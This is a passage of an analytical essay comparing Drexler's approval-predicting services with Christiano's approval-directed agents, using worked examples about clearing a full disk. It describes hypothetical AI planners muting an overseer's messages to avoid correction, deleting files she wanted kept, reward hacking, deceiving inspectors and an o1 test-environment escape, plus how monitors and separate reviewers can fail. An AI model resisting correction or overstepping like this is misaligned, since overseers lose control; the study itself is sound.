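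An approval-predicting service scored only on accuracy similarly scores no better when an action goes ahead than when the planner drops it, but its vendor may have other interests. Drexler warns that if developers compete to meet demand, the most appealing advice will win even when it is harmful, much as false news often attracts the most attention. Customers who want their plans to go through would likewise prefer a lenient approval service.

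### Filling in what a request leaves out

People leave most of what they want unsaid, so Drexler's first use for approval models is to supply a prior for what a request means. A user might tell an assistant to "clear everything off this drive" when the drive also holds her family photographs. Suppose a general model gives a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, that someone in her position wants to keep them. If people who want their photographs gone are three times as likely to use those words as people who want to keep them, the odds fall to 19 to 3, which is still about 86%. An assistant that started with even odds would end at 1 to 3, or 25%, and would probably delete the photographs.

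Priors of this kind also help a system that learns by watching. Russell's example is a robot that sees its owner grind brown beans in a noisy machine every morning and has to work out that she wants coffee. If it already knows that people like coffee and dislike noise, it is less likely to conclude that she enjoys the grinding.

Approval models can also constrain plans. Drexler connects these models with the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's work on low-impact AI, meaning AI designed to keep its unintended effects small. Every action has countless effects, such as moving the air in a room, and a system that tried to minimise them all could not act. A model of approval indicates which effects people consider significant.

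In Drexler's sketch of an automated design system, one component discusses the request with the client, another turns it into technical specifications, and a third generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the client's objectives and against constraints that nobody stated. For example, if a hospital asks for a quieter ward, one effective design would switch off the patient alarms. The hospital probably wouldn't think to forbid this, but the approval model can lead the system to drop the design before anyone sees it. Drexler would also use approval models to question clients about what they want, warn users and regulators of possible harms, and monitor the finished product.

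### Judging an event and foreseeing it

A service that predicts approval may have little information about what will happen. Drexler distinguishes predicting how people would judge an event from predicting the event itself. For example, a town's planning system might propose spraying a marsh to kill mosquitoes. The approval service might estimate that residents would rate the spraying 0.9 if it killed only mosquitoes and 0.05 if it also killed the town's bees.

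A separate forecasting model puts the chance of killing the bees at 2%. If the planner weights the ratings by probability, spraying scores 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.883. But if a better forecast would have put the chance at 40%, the score should have been 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. The approval service predicted the residents' ratings correctly in both cases. The planner sprayed because of a bad forecast, and more data about human opinion would not have helped.

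The service is more useful against plans whose intended results are objectionable. If a robot plans to cook the cat, that outcome is in the plan, so nobody needs to forecast a side effect. Drexler therefore thinks approval models could catch the misguided or perverse plans that feature in many accounts of dangerous AI. This depends on the planner submitting a description that includes its intended results. Drexler would have other AI systems critique plans, and he argues separately that developers can keep such systems from colluding.

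### When to ask a person

Drexler expects models to predict concern, meaning whether people would care, more reliably than approval. For example, it is easy to predict that a family will care who inherits a grandmother's ring, but much harder to predict which grandchild they think should have it. He would therefore have a system ask a person when it expects concern but cannot predict approval.

Take an assistant that is organising a company's move to a new office:

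| Decision | Would people care? | Would they approve? | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack the blue kettle and leave the identical red one | Hardly | Uncertain | Chooses for itself |
| Throw away the staff's personal belongings | Yes | Almost certainly not | Leaves them alone |
| Throw away the portraits of the retired founders | Yes | Uncertain | Asks |

If the assistant considered only its uncertainty, it would ask about the kettle, and if it considered only concern, it would ask about the belongings, where it already knows the answer. Drexler wants the assistant to consult people routinely but to take into account the time this takes them. If an interruption takes three minutes, and the assistant has a 40% chance of making a mistake about the portraits that would take 200 minutes to fix, a three-minute question saves an expected 80 minutes. A 50% chance of a one-minute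 annoyance over the kettle isn't worth the interruption. Drexler would also add each answer to the shared training data, so that everyone else is asked fewer questions.

The rule fails without warning when the model is confident and wrong, or when it doesn't predict that people would care. Requiring consultation in some high-stakes cases, as Christiano proposes, would catch some of these errors. A service could follow the same policy, but people would have to answer more questions.

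### Curing cancer without defining human welfare

Drexler's longest example responds to a scenario by Nate Soares, in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. To make the goal safe, the designer would seemingly have to define everything else that matters to people.

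Drexler doubts that anyone needs to give a single system this goal. Biomedical research includes modelling cells, developing laboratory techniques, running experiments, comparing proposals and managing projects, and different AI systems could do each of these at a superhuman level. Patients, doctors, regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups would still have roles. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of much of this work, so Drexler treats oversight as part of the task.

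In an invented example, the research systems produce 2,000 proposals in a month. Of these, 300 involve large investments, experiments on living subjects or the treatment of patients, the areas where Drexler calls for strong human oversight. The other 1,700 are simulations and cell cultures within approved budgets. Another system describes each proposal's likely consequences for people, and the approval service reads the descriptions. Among the 1,700, it picks out 20 that people would worry about, such as an experiment on cells from a donor who never consented. It also marks the points most likely to cause concern in the 300 that the reviewers must examine anyway, so that they can look at those points first. The reviewers therefore examine 320 proposals in total.

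The service would predict almost universal disapproval of kidnapping. But Drexler's answer to Soares depends more on developers dividing up the work than on these predictions, because kidnapping people would not help a system design one cell culture with a fixed budget. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for a generic system, and he sees no clear technical advantage in doing so. That is a judgement about what developers will find convenient, and it could be wrong even if his design is safer.

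The approval service also cannot decide what the research is for. If the choice is between studying a rare childhood cancer and a common cancer of old age, the service may correctly report that people disagree, but somebody still has to allocate the money.

### Where approval is hard to define

Drexler accepts that the diversity of human preferences is a problem for any approval model with broad uses. He adds that people approve and disapprove of each other's preferences. For instance, a majority may dislike a harmless religious custom, and a service that reported this accurately could lead an agent to refuse a believer's ordinary request. The developers would have to decide whether to count disapproval from people an action doesn't affect. When the interviewer raised differing values, Russell mentioned that machines could err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but said this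 might be difficult. Doing nothing about the cancer budget also leaves some patients without treatment.

Drexler thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. The classic problems of giving an AI system the right values return in those broader tasks. An approval model could still reduce some of these problems, especially the danger that a system satisfies the words of a request in a way nobody wanted. He wants the required quality of judgement to depend on the task, so a model good enough for parking a car may be useless for reforming a pension system.

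People can also use accurate predictions for bad purposes. In the talk, Drexler expects that companies and political campaigns will help bring about approval models, because they want to predict people's desires in order to sell them things or "brainwash" them. He is more worried about what people will do with such capabilities than about the predictor itself.

### After the arrival of language models

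After the release of GPT-4, Drexler returned to his report and thought this part had already come true. Large language models learn from the kind of written record that Russell described, and they can predict human approval well enough to reject a plan to maximise paperclips or to make people happy by forced brain surgery. Drexler noted that most imagined AI disasters involve felonies, so a system could avoid many of them by consulting the law.

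He had also imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He now thought general agents were easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. Language models could also play the part of a hostile agent if someone prompted them to.

Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* nevertheless keeps the main structure. Developers train a model and then deploy it, and "a frozen model is stable" because it works without modifying itself. Competing systems propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other systems, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. Drexler sees the spread of products that combine several models as a sign that the field is moving towards the structure he describes. He still considers deception by AI systems, human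 misuse and reward hacking (behaviour that scores highly but that the designer would reject if they understood it) real risks, but he regards them as problems of engineering and governance.

The popularity of combined systems shows that developers find them useful, but it is weaker evidence that they are safe. General language models also change what "separate" means in Drexler's proposal. In 2019 he could picture an approval predictor and a planner as different programs with different training. A developer can now use two copies of one model with different instructions. The copies have separate tasks and permissions but share knowledge, so if the planner wrongly rates a harmful plan as good, the approval service may make the same error.

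## The argument that a predictor joined to a search becomes an agent

If another component searches for the action that Drexler's service rates highest, the combination makes the same choices as an approval-directed agent. On this view, the whole system's behavior depends on what the developer connects the predictor to, so it can't be inferred from the label "service".

Christiano's description supports this. In his Arbital essay, the agent built on a question-answering model needs only a loop that queries the model about each action and then takes the action with the highest expected answer. A programmer could write the loop in a few lines.

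The same loop could query Drexler's service. With the same predictor, candidate actions and information, it would choose the same action whether the predictor ran inside the agent or on a remote server.

Drexler himself lists predictors as building blocks for active systems. One predictor might estimate the outcome of an action, and another might estimate whether people would approve of that outcome. He imagines a car that uses such predictions to steer towards a destination its user has chosen. But a search that uses these two predictors would rate outcomes, which can make it a different kind of agent.

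In the full-disk example, "delete old projects" gets 0.10 because the overseer would object to anyone deleting them without asking. Suppose the developer instead has one service forecast what will happen and another predict how the overseer would rate each result. There is a 90% chance that she never needs the projects again, and she would rate having 300 GB free and nothing missing at 0.98. There is a 10% chance that she does need them, which she would rate 0.02. Deletion now scores 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884. If no other action scores above 0.85, the search deletes the projects. The developer has built a goal-directed agent that seeks an outcome the overseer would like. The same predictor and search could also have made an approval-directed agent.

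### Four ways to connect one predictor

Suppose the predictor rates actions again, giving 0.90 to deleting temporary files, 0.80 to asking first, 0.70 to archiving the old projects and 0.10 to deleting them.

The developer could show these numbers to the overseer. If she needs a lot of space this afternoon, she might archive the projects despite their lower score. She makes the choice, so the system isn't approval-directed. She can compare every score with her own opinion and replace the predictor without changing anything else. But if she habitually picks the highest-scoring option, she and the software together will act as an approval-directed agent would.

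The predictor could instead veto any of the planner's proposals that score below a threshold, as in the first disk example. With the threshold at 0.85, only deleting the temporary files passes, which leaves the planner with the same action an approval-directed agent would choose. A veto becomes more like approval-direction as the threshold approaches the highest available score. The same can happen at a lower threshold if the planner is allowed to try again, because a planner that keeps rewording a blocked proposal until it passes is searching for a high score. The overseer can read the list of blocked proposals, change the threshold, and replace the planner or the predictor separately.

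The system becomes approval-directed by definition when the predictor ranks a list of options and the software carries out the highest-ranked one. Suppose a program generates 10,000 possible clean-up commands and submits them all to the predictor. The highest-scoring command might be one that nobody had considered, such as deleting the installers for programs already on the computer, which frees 60 GB and scores 0.93. A list this long also gives the search more chances to find an action that the predictor overrates. The overseer can still look up any score, replace the predictor or restrict the list, but nobody decides whether to run the chosen command after the predictor scores it.

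Finally, the developer could use the predictor to train a policy, a second model that chooses what to do. The predictor would then play the same role as a reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. The policy practises on thousands of simulated full disks. The predictor scores each command the policy issues, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring commands more likely. The developer can then remove the predictor, and the finished policy issues commands for real disks without necessarily estimating any ratings.

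This policy has learned the predictor's judgements. If the training worked perfectly, it would take the same actions that the ranked menu would have produced, but it might not be approval-directed in the strict sense, because it may not compare ratings. The overseer has no scores to read or threshold to adjust, and replacing the predictor has no effect until someone retrains the policy. The overseer could restore the veto by keeping the old predictor and having it check the policy's commands.

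Such a policy may not want approval. Drexler distinguishes the developers, the training system and the trained agent, and points out that the scores guide the training system and need not be of any value to the agent. A policy that had learned to free space without drawing complaints might score as well as one that had learned what the overseer thinks of each action, but the two might behave differently when she was on holiday and unable to complain. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger calls the question of whether a trained model is really trying to accomplish the objective its developers trained it on inner alignment. He thinks inspection after training could catch some such failures, but probably not a model that was actively trying to deceive the inspectors.

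### The pull towards agents

Developers could avoid all this by only showing the predictions to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work this way, as Google Maps does. Such a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then presents its calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all existing software.

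In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues instead that people will prefer agents to tools, just as someone who consults a map to get somewhere will prefer a car that drives them there. Branwen also appeals to Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits how much time can be saved by speeding up the other parts. Suppose a program takes 3 seconds to plan and run a clean-up, and the overseer takes 27 seconds to read the proposal. An infinitely fast program would cut the total from 30 seconds to 27, whereas removing the overseer would cut it to 3.

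People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and the humans chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the human partner's errors, including misclicks. The comparison with approval is imperfect. The rules of chess determine who won, but an approval prediction is right only if it matches the overseer's considered judgement. Although a predictor can be quicker and more careful than she is when she is busy, it cannot be a better authority on what she would think after a few hours of thought.

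Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to study and how long to think. An approval predictor that could pick which cases volunteers label would probably learn more from each answer than one that received a random sample. The service would then make some choices itself, though choosing survey questions is very different from deleting files. Branwen adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This argument depends on the agent having enough data to learn when to refrain.

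A tool might even recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that must find the best plan using whatever resources its owner has, including the tool itself. If the overseer asks for the best way to keep her disk clear, the answer may be to let the tool delete files whenever necessary.

The economic incentive may be large. The American research organisation RAND modelled the years 2025 to 2045 and found that an economy that adopted agents would grow an average of 3.8 percentage points faster a year than one that kept AI as a tool. The agent scenario assumes that the safety problems are solved, so the figure is better evidence of why companies will want agents than of what agents would be worth if those problems remained.

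*Aren't AIs just tools?* makes the stronger claim that developers cannot keep AIs docile just by wanting to, because training them to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model escaping its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 had a task to complete and could run commands, so the example is evidence about models that have already been given a way to act in the world. A predictor that returns a single number has much less opportunity for this kind of initiative.

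### Assembling an agent from services

Drexler's critics also doubted that collections of services would stay separate. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo imagines a company in which one AI service proposes strategy and another carries it out. Once the chief executive can no longer improve on either, the company has no reason to keep her in the process. The services merge into one system, and the owners may tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

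Even if the services stay separate, something has to coordinate them. A coordinator that could handle any new task would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. An approval predictor would offer little protection if the coordinator decided when to use it and what inputs to give it.

Ngo further argues that a system will be uncompetitive if people have to understand how its parts divide the work and communicate. Today's methods often do better when training determines both. An approval rating is an interface that people can understand, because it reduces everything the predictor has worked out to a number. A developer who cared only about performance might instead let the planner use the predictor's internal calculations directly. This would give the planner more information but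 leave the overseer with no rating to check.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who published a summary of Drexler's report in 2019, expects something similar. He thinks services will come first because structured systems need less computing power. But once developers can build a unified agent, he expects it to do better at most tasks, as systems trained end to end have in computer vision and language. He still mentions using approval models to sanity-check any plan before anyone enacts it.

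In the discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to debates on AI safety, asked what would stop someone in a hurry from assembling an agent out of services. They could take a strategic planner, remove whatever made its plans readable to people, and feed the plans straight to machines. A bounded planning service asked to cure cancer might then produce a plan that killed everyone. Shah replied that the danger would lie in the plan rather than in the planner's own goals. He thought this should be easier to deal with but admitted he couldn't really say why. One possible reason is that people or other services can examine a plan before it is carried out, unless the developer has removed that stage.

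In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) found Drexler's picture plausible but expected pressure to build agents eventually, because a system that hands its plans to people gets less done. He wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed, and he reached no firm conclusion.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler answers that the argument about speed applies only to some decisions. He expects machines to take over missile defence and fast financial trading, where a human would be too slow. A company's or a country's strategy develops over months or years, so the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer several excellent options, and a leader who is short of time can pick one quickly. Leaders can also approve in advance a strategy that permits rapid responses, as in American nuclear strategy. He thinks leaders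 will keep their authority because giving it up would increase risk for little benefit.

This is more convincing for the chief executive than for the owner of the full disk. A chief executive makes few strategic decisions and has good reason to spend time on each. A coding agent's small requests are each too minor to justify a menu of options, and they are the decisions people are most eager to stop being involved in.

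Drexler also disputes that end-to-end training favours a single undifferentiated system. A child chasing a ball is rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a driving system trained only on driving would model children poorly. It would do better to use a model of human behaviour trained on many kinds of situation. An approval predictor benefits from broad training in the same way, because people's opinions about deleting files also appear in novels and advice columns. Large language models have since learned many tasks in a single network, which supports Shah's expectation. Yet the developers of the 2026 coding agents, which run on such models, still have a separate reviewer check some actions before the agent takes them.

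Drexler accepts that somebody could build an agent out of services. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous general agents, and he expects people to build such agents unless somebody actively prevents it. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he adds that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". But he claims that a set of services doesn't have to behave as a single agent. Anyone who treats it as one ignores the fact that a client can put a question to one service or to its competitor, and can ask a third to criticise the answers.

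He is right about sets that someone has organised this way. But a predictor connected to a loop has no competitor or critic, and it behaves as an agent even if it is only a small part of a larger market.

### What separation still allows

Two systems can make identical choices and still differ in what people can learn about them and change. Drexler points out that developers can test a model of human preferences by itself, which avoids the confusion of testing it inside a system that has its own goals and possibly reasons to deceive. Testers could send the disk predictor thousands of descriptions, including disastrous actions they would never let an agent attempt, and compare its answers with people's ratings. If they could test only a trained policy, they would see that it had deleted the projects but might not know whether it had misjudged the owner's wishes or failed to notice that there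 was no backup.

Separate components also leave better records. Shah explains that Drexler's services communicate through defined channels, so people can work out what information a service could have and monitor which other services it uses. If the planner deletes the projects after receiving a score of 0.10, the log shows that it ignored a correct warning, and the developer would repair the planner. If the score was 0.90 because the planner had left out "no backup", the log shows the omission, and the developer would change who writes the descriptions.

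The predictor and the planner can also receive different information. For example, the predictor could get the list of affected files directly from the operating system, so it would not have to rely on the planner's description of them as "redundant copies". The developer could also withhold the planner's arguments for the deletion, because they might persuade the predictor just as they might persuade a person.

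This is part of Drexler's case that developers can prevent collusion between AI systems. He thinks collusion is hardest among many systems with different histories and knowledge, especially if any one critic can expose a bad proposal. A fixed predictor that keeps no memory between queries cannot negotiate with the planner or adapt to its purposes. Using two copies of one language model as planner and predictor gives less assurance against collusion, because they share the same training and knowledge.

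A system that chooses actions can still have all of these advantages, because they come from keeping the predictor separate while the system is running. Christiano's question-answering predictor is already separate from the loop that queries it, so a developer could test it, log its answers and replace it in the same way. An approval-directed agent built like this would be easier to examine than a policy that had absorbed its reward model.

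### Approved steps and an unapproved whole

A developer might instead give every component its own approval predictor and expect the combined system to be acceptable. Christiano warns that an agent made of approval-directed parts is not the same as a single approval-directed agent with the same overseer. He expects steps that the overseer rates highly to add up to behaviour she would approve of, but only if she is coherent, which requires her ratings of the steps to fit her view of where they lead.

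In the full-disk example, suppose one component manages the computer and another manages a backup drive. Both devices are full, and both hold the old projects. The components query the service at the same time.

| Action submitted to the service | Predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Delete the projects from the computer, since the backup drive has a copy | 0.92 |
| Delete the projects from the backup drive, since the computer has the originals | 0.90 |
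| Delete both copies | 0.10 |

Each component gets a high rating for its own deletion, and the projects are lost. Both descriptions were true when the components sent them, and the predictor rated both accurately. A single agent that considered the two deletions together would have seen the 0.10 rating. The developer could prevent the loss by making the components take turns and describe the current state of both drives each time.

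Better information does not always make an overseer's ratings coherent. Suppose a component offers each month to compress her photographs, removing 3% of the remaining detail. She can't see the difference and would rate each round 0.90, even if she knew about the earlier ones. After 30 rounds, the photographs keep 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, of their original detail. She would have rated that result 0.05 if anyone had proposed it at the start. Her monthly ratings conflict with her rating of the result, so she fails Christiano's coherence condition. To catch this, the service would also have to rate the total change from the original photographs.

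Rating small steps can also block things the overseer wants. To archive the projects, the system copies them to slower storage, checks the copies and deletes the originals. If the service receives only the final command, it may return the same 0.10 rating it gives to deleting the projects outright, and the archiving stops halfway.

Drexler also argues that a whole can differ from its parts, and he mostly finds this reassuring. A collection of rational agents need not pursue any single goal, because there is no standard way to add up their preferences and their interactions can leave all of them worse off than necessary. But the two components had no common goal either, and they still deleted both copies of the projects. Drexler does call for research on harmful behaviour that emerges when services interact. Testing the components separately would not have revealed the danger, because each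 worked as its developer intended.

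## Whether the overseer's ends stay outside the system

Four questions test whether a design keeps the overseer's ends external, so that she alone sets and changes them:

1. Does the system rank future states of the world for itself?
2. When the overseer changes her mind, does its behaviour follow, and does it have a reason to resist?
3. What does it do when she is silent?
4. Who decides which questions to put to the predictor?

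A goal-directed agent with the objective of emptying a disk does badly right away, because it compares possible futures by how empty the disk is.

### Ranking actions and ranking futures

Issa Rice records the objection that an approval-directed agent still looks for the highest score, and that its designer has therefore only replaced gigabytes with ratings.

Whether the overseer's ends stay outside the system depends on which ratings the agent counts. An agent with approval as its goal would choose actions to maximize the total of its future ratings. Christiano's agent counts only the rating of its present action. Abram Demski makes the same distinction in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018).

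In the full-disk example, suppose the agent can either delete temporary files, which the overseer would rate 0.90, or install a new clean-up tool, which she would rate 0.60 because she dislikes software she did not ask for. The tool would raise her ratings of the next ten clean-ups from 0.90 to 0.95. An agent that maximises the sum of its ratings would install the tool, since it gets 0.60 + 10 × 0.95 = 10.1 with the tool and 11 × 0.90 = 9.9 without it. The approval-directed agent compares only the ratings for the current choice, 0.60 and 0.90, and deletes the files. The overseer judges whether the future benefit justifies the installation, and if she thinks it does, she can rate the installation above 0.90 and the agent will install the tool.

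Rohin Shah gives a more general reply in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). Much writing on AI risk assumes that a superintelligent agent must maximise some utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, over the long term. This assumption usually rests on coherence arguments, which show that an agent with preferences can be exploited if it doesn't follow expected utility theory. Shah points out that these arguments don't show that an intelligent system must have preferences in the first place. One reader added that a utility function can describe the behaviour of anything, even a rock, which "optimises" for keeping its molecules together. Saying that an approval-directed agent maximises something is therefore true but uninformative, and it is more useful to ask whether the agent has a reason to steer the future.

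Shah lists Christiano's corrigible AI (AI that helps people correct it) and Drexler's services as possible alternatives to long-term goal pursuit. He concedes that each has a version that optimises for a single goal. For instance, a service could pursue its total reward over all time instead of its reward in the current task. He doesn't claim to know how to build the versions he wants, and he thinks economic efficiency will probably favour goal-directed systems by default. The objection therefore fails logically, but a developer still has to find out which kind of system training has produced.

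Drexler's predictor passes this test easily, since it returns a rating and stops, but the component that queries it may not. For example, a planner told to free as much space as possible, using only actions rated above 0.60, ranks the futures those actions allow by gigabytes freed. Shah's sketch of a services system limits how long each service can pursue a goal. One service spends an hour producing a plan, and another spends an hour carrying out the next step and leaves instructions for the step after that. Each may pursue a goal for its hour, but neither optimises over the long term.

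The planner's task may also come from someone other than the overseer. If a vendor ships the planner with the instruction to keep every disk below 80% full, that aim comes from outside the program, but it isn't the overseer's aim unless she knows about it and can change it.

### When the overseer changes her mind

Steve Omohundro argued that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A system whose goal is an empty disk will predict a fuller disk if somebody changes that goal, so it has reason to prevent the change. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) treats act-based agents, including approval-directed ones, as an exception. Such an agent follows the overseer's preferences about whether to protect its objective, just as it shuts down if she rates shutting down highly.

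In his Arbital essay, Christiano applies the same reasoning to changes in the agent's design. A way of making decisions is reflectively stable if a system that uses it would choose to keep using it. Goal-directed behaviour is usually reflectively stable, because someone who wants a thing generally wants to keep wanting it. Christiano writes that an approval-directed agent inherits its stability, or instability, from the overseer. It remains approval-directed if she disapproves of changes to its decision procedure, and it accepts a replacement if she approves of one.

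Inherited stability can also work against the overseer. Suppose she knows that she hoards files, so on Sunday she tells the system to delete her old projects on Friday and ignore any later pleas. On Thursday she pleads with it to keep them. Christiano's definition is based on how she would rate an action if she understood the current situation, which suggests that Thursday's judgement should count. But a model built from Sunday's ratings might give a high score to ignoring her. The designer has to specify whose judgement counts, and from what time.

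In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and colleagues examine a related problem with agents that judge plans by their current reward function. If such an agent takes into account that a user may later change the function, it has a reason to prevent the change. In their example, the agent's best strategy is to avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. An agent that ignores possible changes when it plans has no such reason. Judging plans by current standards is therefore not enough to make a system accept correction. The approval-directed agent has some protection because it doesn't plan for later ratings, and because an overseer would probably not approve of it avoiding her.

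A planner that uses Drexler's service can have the same reason to resist. Suppose its task is to free as much space as possible this week, and 300 GB of old projects are locked until Thursday. It estimates a 50% chance that the owner will forbid their deletion before then. It could mute her messages, but in the time that takes it could have cleared 40 GB of other files. It expects to free 300 GB if it mutes the messages and 40 + 0.5 × 300 = 190 GB if it doesn't. If its task ended today, it would leave the messages alone, because it would free 40 GB that way and nothing by muting them.

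The approval service would give muting a very low rating, and a planner constrained by that rating would not choose it. The predictor has no incentive to resist when a developer replaces it with a newer version, because a fixed model that only answers queries gains nothing by staying in use. But to keep the whole system correctable, the developer also has to make the planner accept new tasks and limit how far ahead it plans for its current one.

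*MONA* gives a formal version of this argument for trained agents. Its method rewards an agent only for the present step, with a rating that includes the overseer's view of what the action will lead to. A theorem shows that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning does. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its present rating. The theorem covers only the incentives that this training creates, and the paper warns that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue things its training doesn't directly encourage.

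An agent with the rough understanding of people that Christiano considers sufficient would also know that its overseer wants the off button to work. He argues that judging whether a described plan would mislead someone is much easier than devising the deception. He contrasts the approval-directed agent with one that shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves them. If that agent's values differed slightly from hers, it would have a reason to oppose her when she tried to fix the difference.

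Christiano expects the advantage to carry over to later systems. An agent with a distorted objective will generally build successors that share the distortion, but a corrigible agent with a slightly wrong model of the overseer can still predict that she would want its successors to have a better one. He compares corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because small errors tend to correct themselves.

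This argument mostly covers situations like those in training, and Christiano sets aside how reliable the predictor is in other situations. He thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for cases that make the model fail. The argument therefore leaves a large gap, since an agent may stop reliably when its owner presses a familiar button but mispredict what she wants when her instruction to stop arrives through an automated message during an unfamiliar task.

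### When the overseer is silent

An approval-directed agent can act without hearing from the overseer. In the version that learns from examples, it predicts what the overseer will say about an action, "if Hugh says anything at all" (Hugh is the overseer in Christiano's essay), and acts on that prediction. If the overseer is silent, the agent continues to act on predicted approval unless it predicts that the overseer would rather it waited or asked.

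The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts Christiano's methods for building approval-directed agents but likes the underlying idea. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he explains why the overseer has to be imaginary. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Useful AI systems would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations, and nobody could hire enough people to make them, so a learned substitute has to do it. Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute and the real person disagree.

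His analogy involves a man called Alex, who is proud of being honest because he admires Hugh, and Hugh values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would be impressed. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he is unlikely to go through with it. Imagined approval can therefore discourage deception even when the deception would win real approval.

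However, Alex is guided only by what he believes Hugh values. Byrnes notes that the admired person could even be a cartoon character. A system could likewise keep following the wishes of an overseer who has since changed her mind, left the company or died. One reader objected that if imagined approval diverges from what is good, no feedback corrects it. Byrnes offers no solution and says he doesn't yet know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

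The imagined overseer may also differ from the real one because the definition gives her time to think, and Christiano admits that long reflection might change her priorities. Suppose the owner of the disk wants to keep her old projects today. After an imagined year of thinking about possessions, she might decide that nobody should keep old work, and the agent would then delete the projects. It would be hard to tell whether the year had made her wiser or only changed her views, and the real owner would have had no say.

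Christiano prefers to give the overseer a few hours at her desk, which would leave less time for such changes and may be enough. In an example on Arbital, a system must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to judge which box is more likely to contain it, using at least as much evidence and thought as the system.

This works well while the system knows little more than the overseer does. If it can do a year of human thinking in an afternoon, she may need to reflect for a year, or get help from other AI systems, to match it. The designer must then choose between a short reflection, which keeps the imagined overseer close to the real one but limits the agent's ability, and a longer one, which may change what she wants.

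Staying close to the real overseer also has a drawback. In a discussion below Shah's essay, Wei Dai argued that systems that depend on people inherit their problems, including values that drift and judgement that others can manipulate. A goal-directed agent might avoid some of these problems if its goal came from an idealised version of humanity. Shah replied that the goal would have to come from people in any case, and that real people could choose to defer to idealised ones. Dai answered that somebody might corrupt them before they did. Keeping the ends outside the system protects the overseer from a system with its own aims, but a bad or deceived overseer could still use the system to do harm.

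Drexler's predictor does nothing when nobody queries it, but the planner may have a standing task that lasts for months, and the owner's silence won't end it. Six months of silence need not trigger Drexler's recourse rule, because the model's confidence in her approval may be as high as it was on the first day. A developer could make each task expire after a month unless the owner renews it. The same expiry date would work for an approval-directed agent.

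### Choosing the questions

In the simplest version of Christiano's agent, a loop runs the predictor on every available action, so the agent can't act without a rating. The designer still decides which actions are on the list and how the query describes the overseer. A more capable agent may generate the list itself. It then determines which actions the overseer gets to judge, even hypothetically, unless her approval also guides that step.

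With a separate service, the planner has more discretion. It may query the service about deleting files but not about moving them, and then the service's ability to predict that the owner would hate having files moved has no effect. The owner could take this choice away from the planner by making the operating system query the service before every command that changes her files. She, or whoever she trusts to configure the computer, would then decide which actions need a rating.

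The question put to the predictor must also specify whose approval to estimate. Drexler's general model would supply a strong prior, which the owner's ratings would then adjust. A strong prior helps when the owner has said nothing, but it can outweigh what she does say.

Suppose the general model predicts that 80% of people would approve of deleting projects they haven't opened for five years. The developer counts this prediction as 20 earlier ratings, 16 of them favourable. The owner, an archivist, has objected to all five deletions proposed so far. The updated estimate is 16/(20 + 5) = 0.64, so a planner with a threshold of 0.60 would go ahead with a sixth. Two more objections would lower the estimate to 16/27, or 0.59. If the developer had counted the general prediction as only two ratings, the estimate after five objections would be 1.6/(2 + 5) = 0.23.

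An approval-directed agent that used the same prior would make the same mistake, even though its definition refers to a particular overseer. In both designs, the weight of the prior determines how often the owner must repeat herself. If she says outright that the projects must stay, the developer should treat that as final until she changes her mind, rather than as one more rating to average with strangers' opinions.

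### Monday's predictor on Tuesday

On Monday, the owner says her old projects are expendable. That evening the developer updates the predictor, which now rates deleting them at 0.92. On Tuesday morning she learns that a former client is suing her and decides she must keep everything. The disk fills up on Tuesday afternoon, before the next update.

If the overseer has told nobody about her change of mind, both designs fail. The approval-directed agent deletes the projects because that has the highest predicted approval, at 0.92, compared with 0.90 for deleting temporary files and 0.80 for asking first. The planner also deletes them, because that frees the most space among the options that meet its approval threshold of 0.60. Both systems have served an aim that the overseer gave up that morning, rather than defending one of their own.

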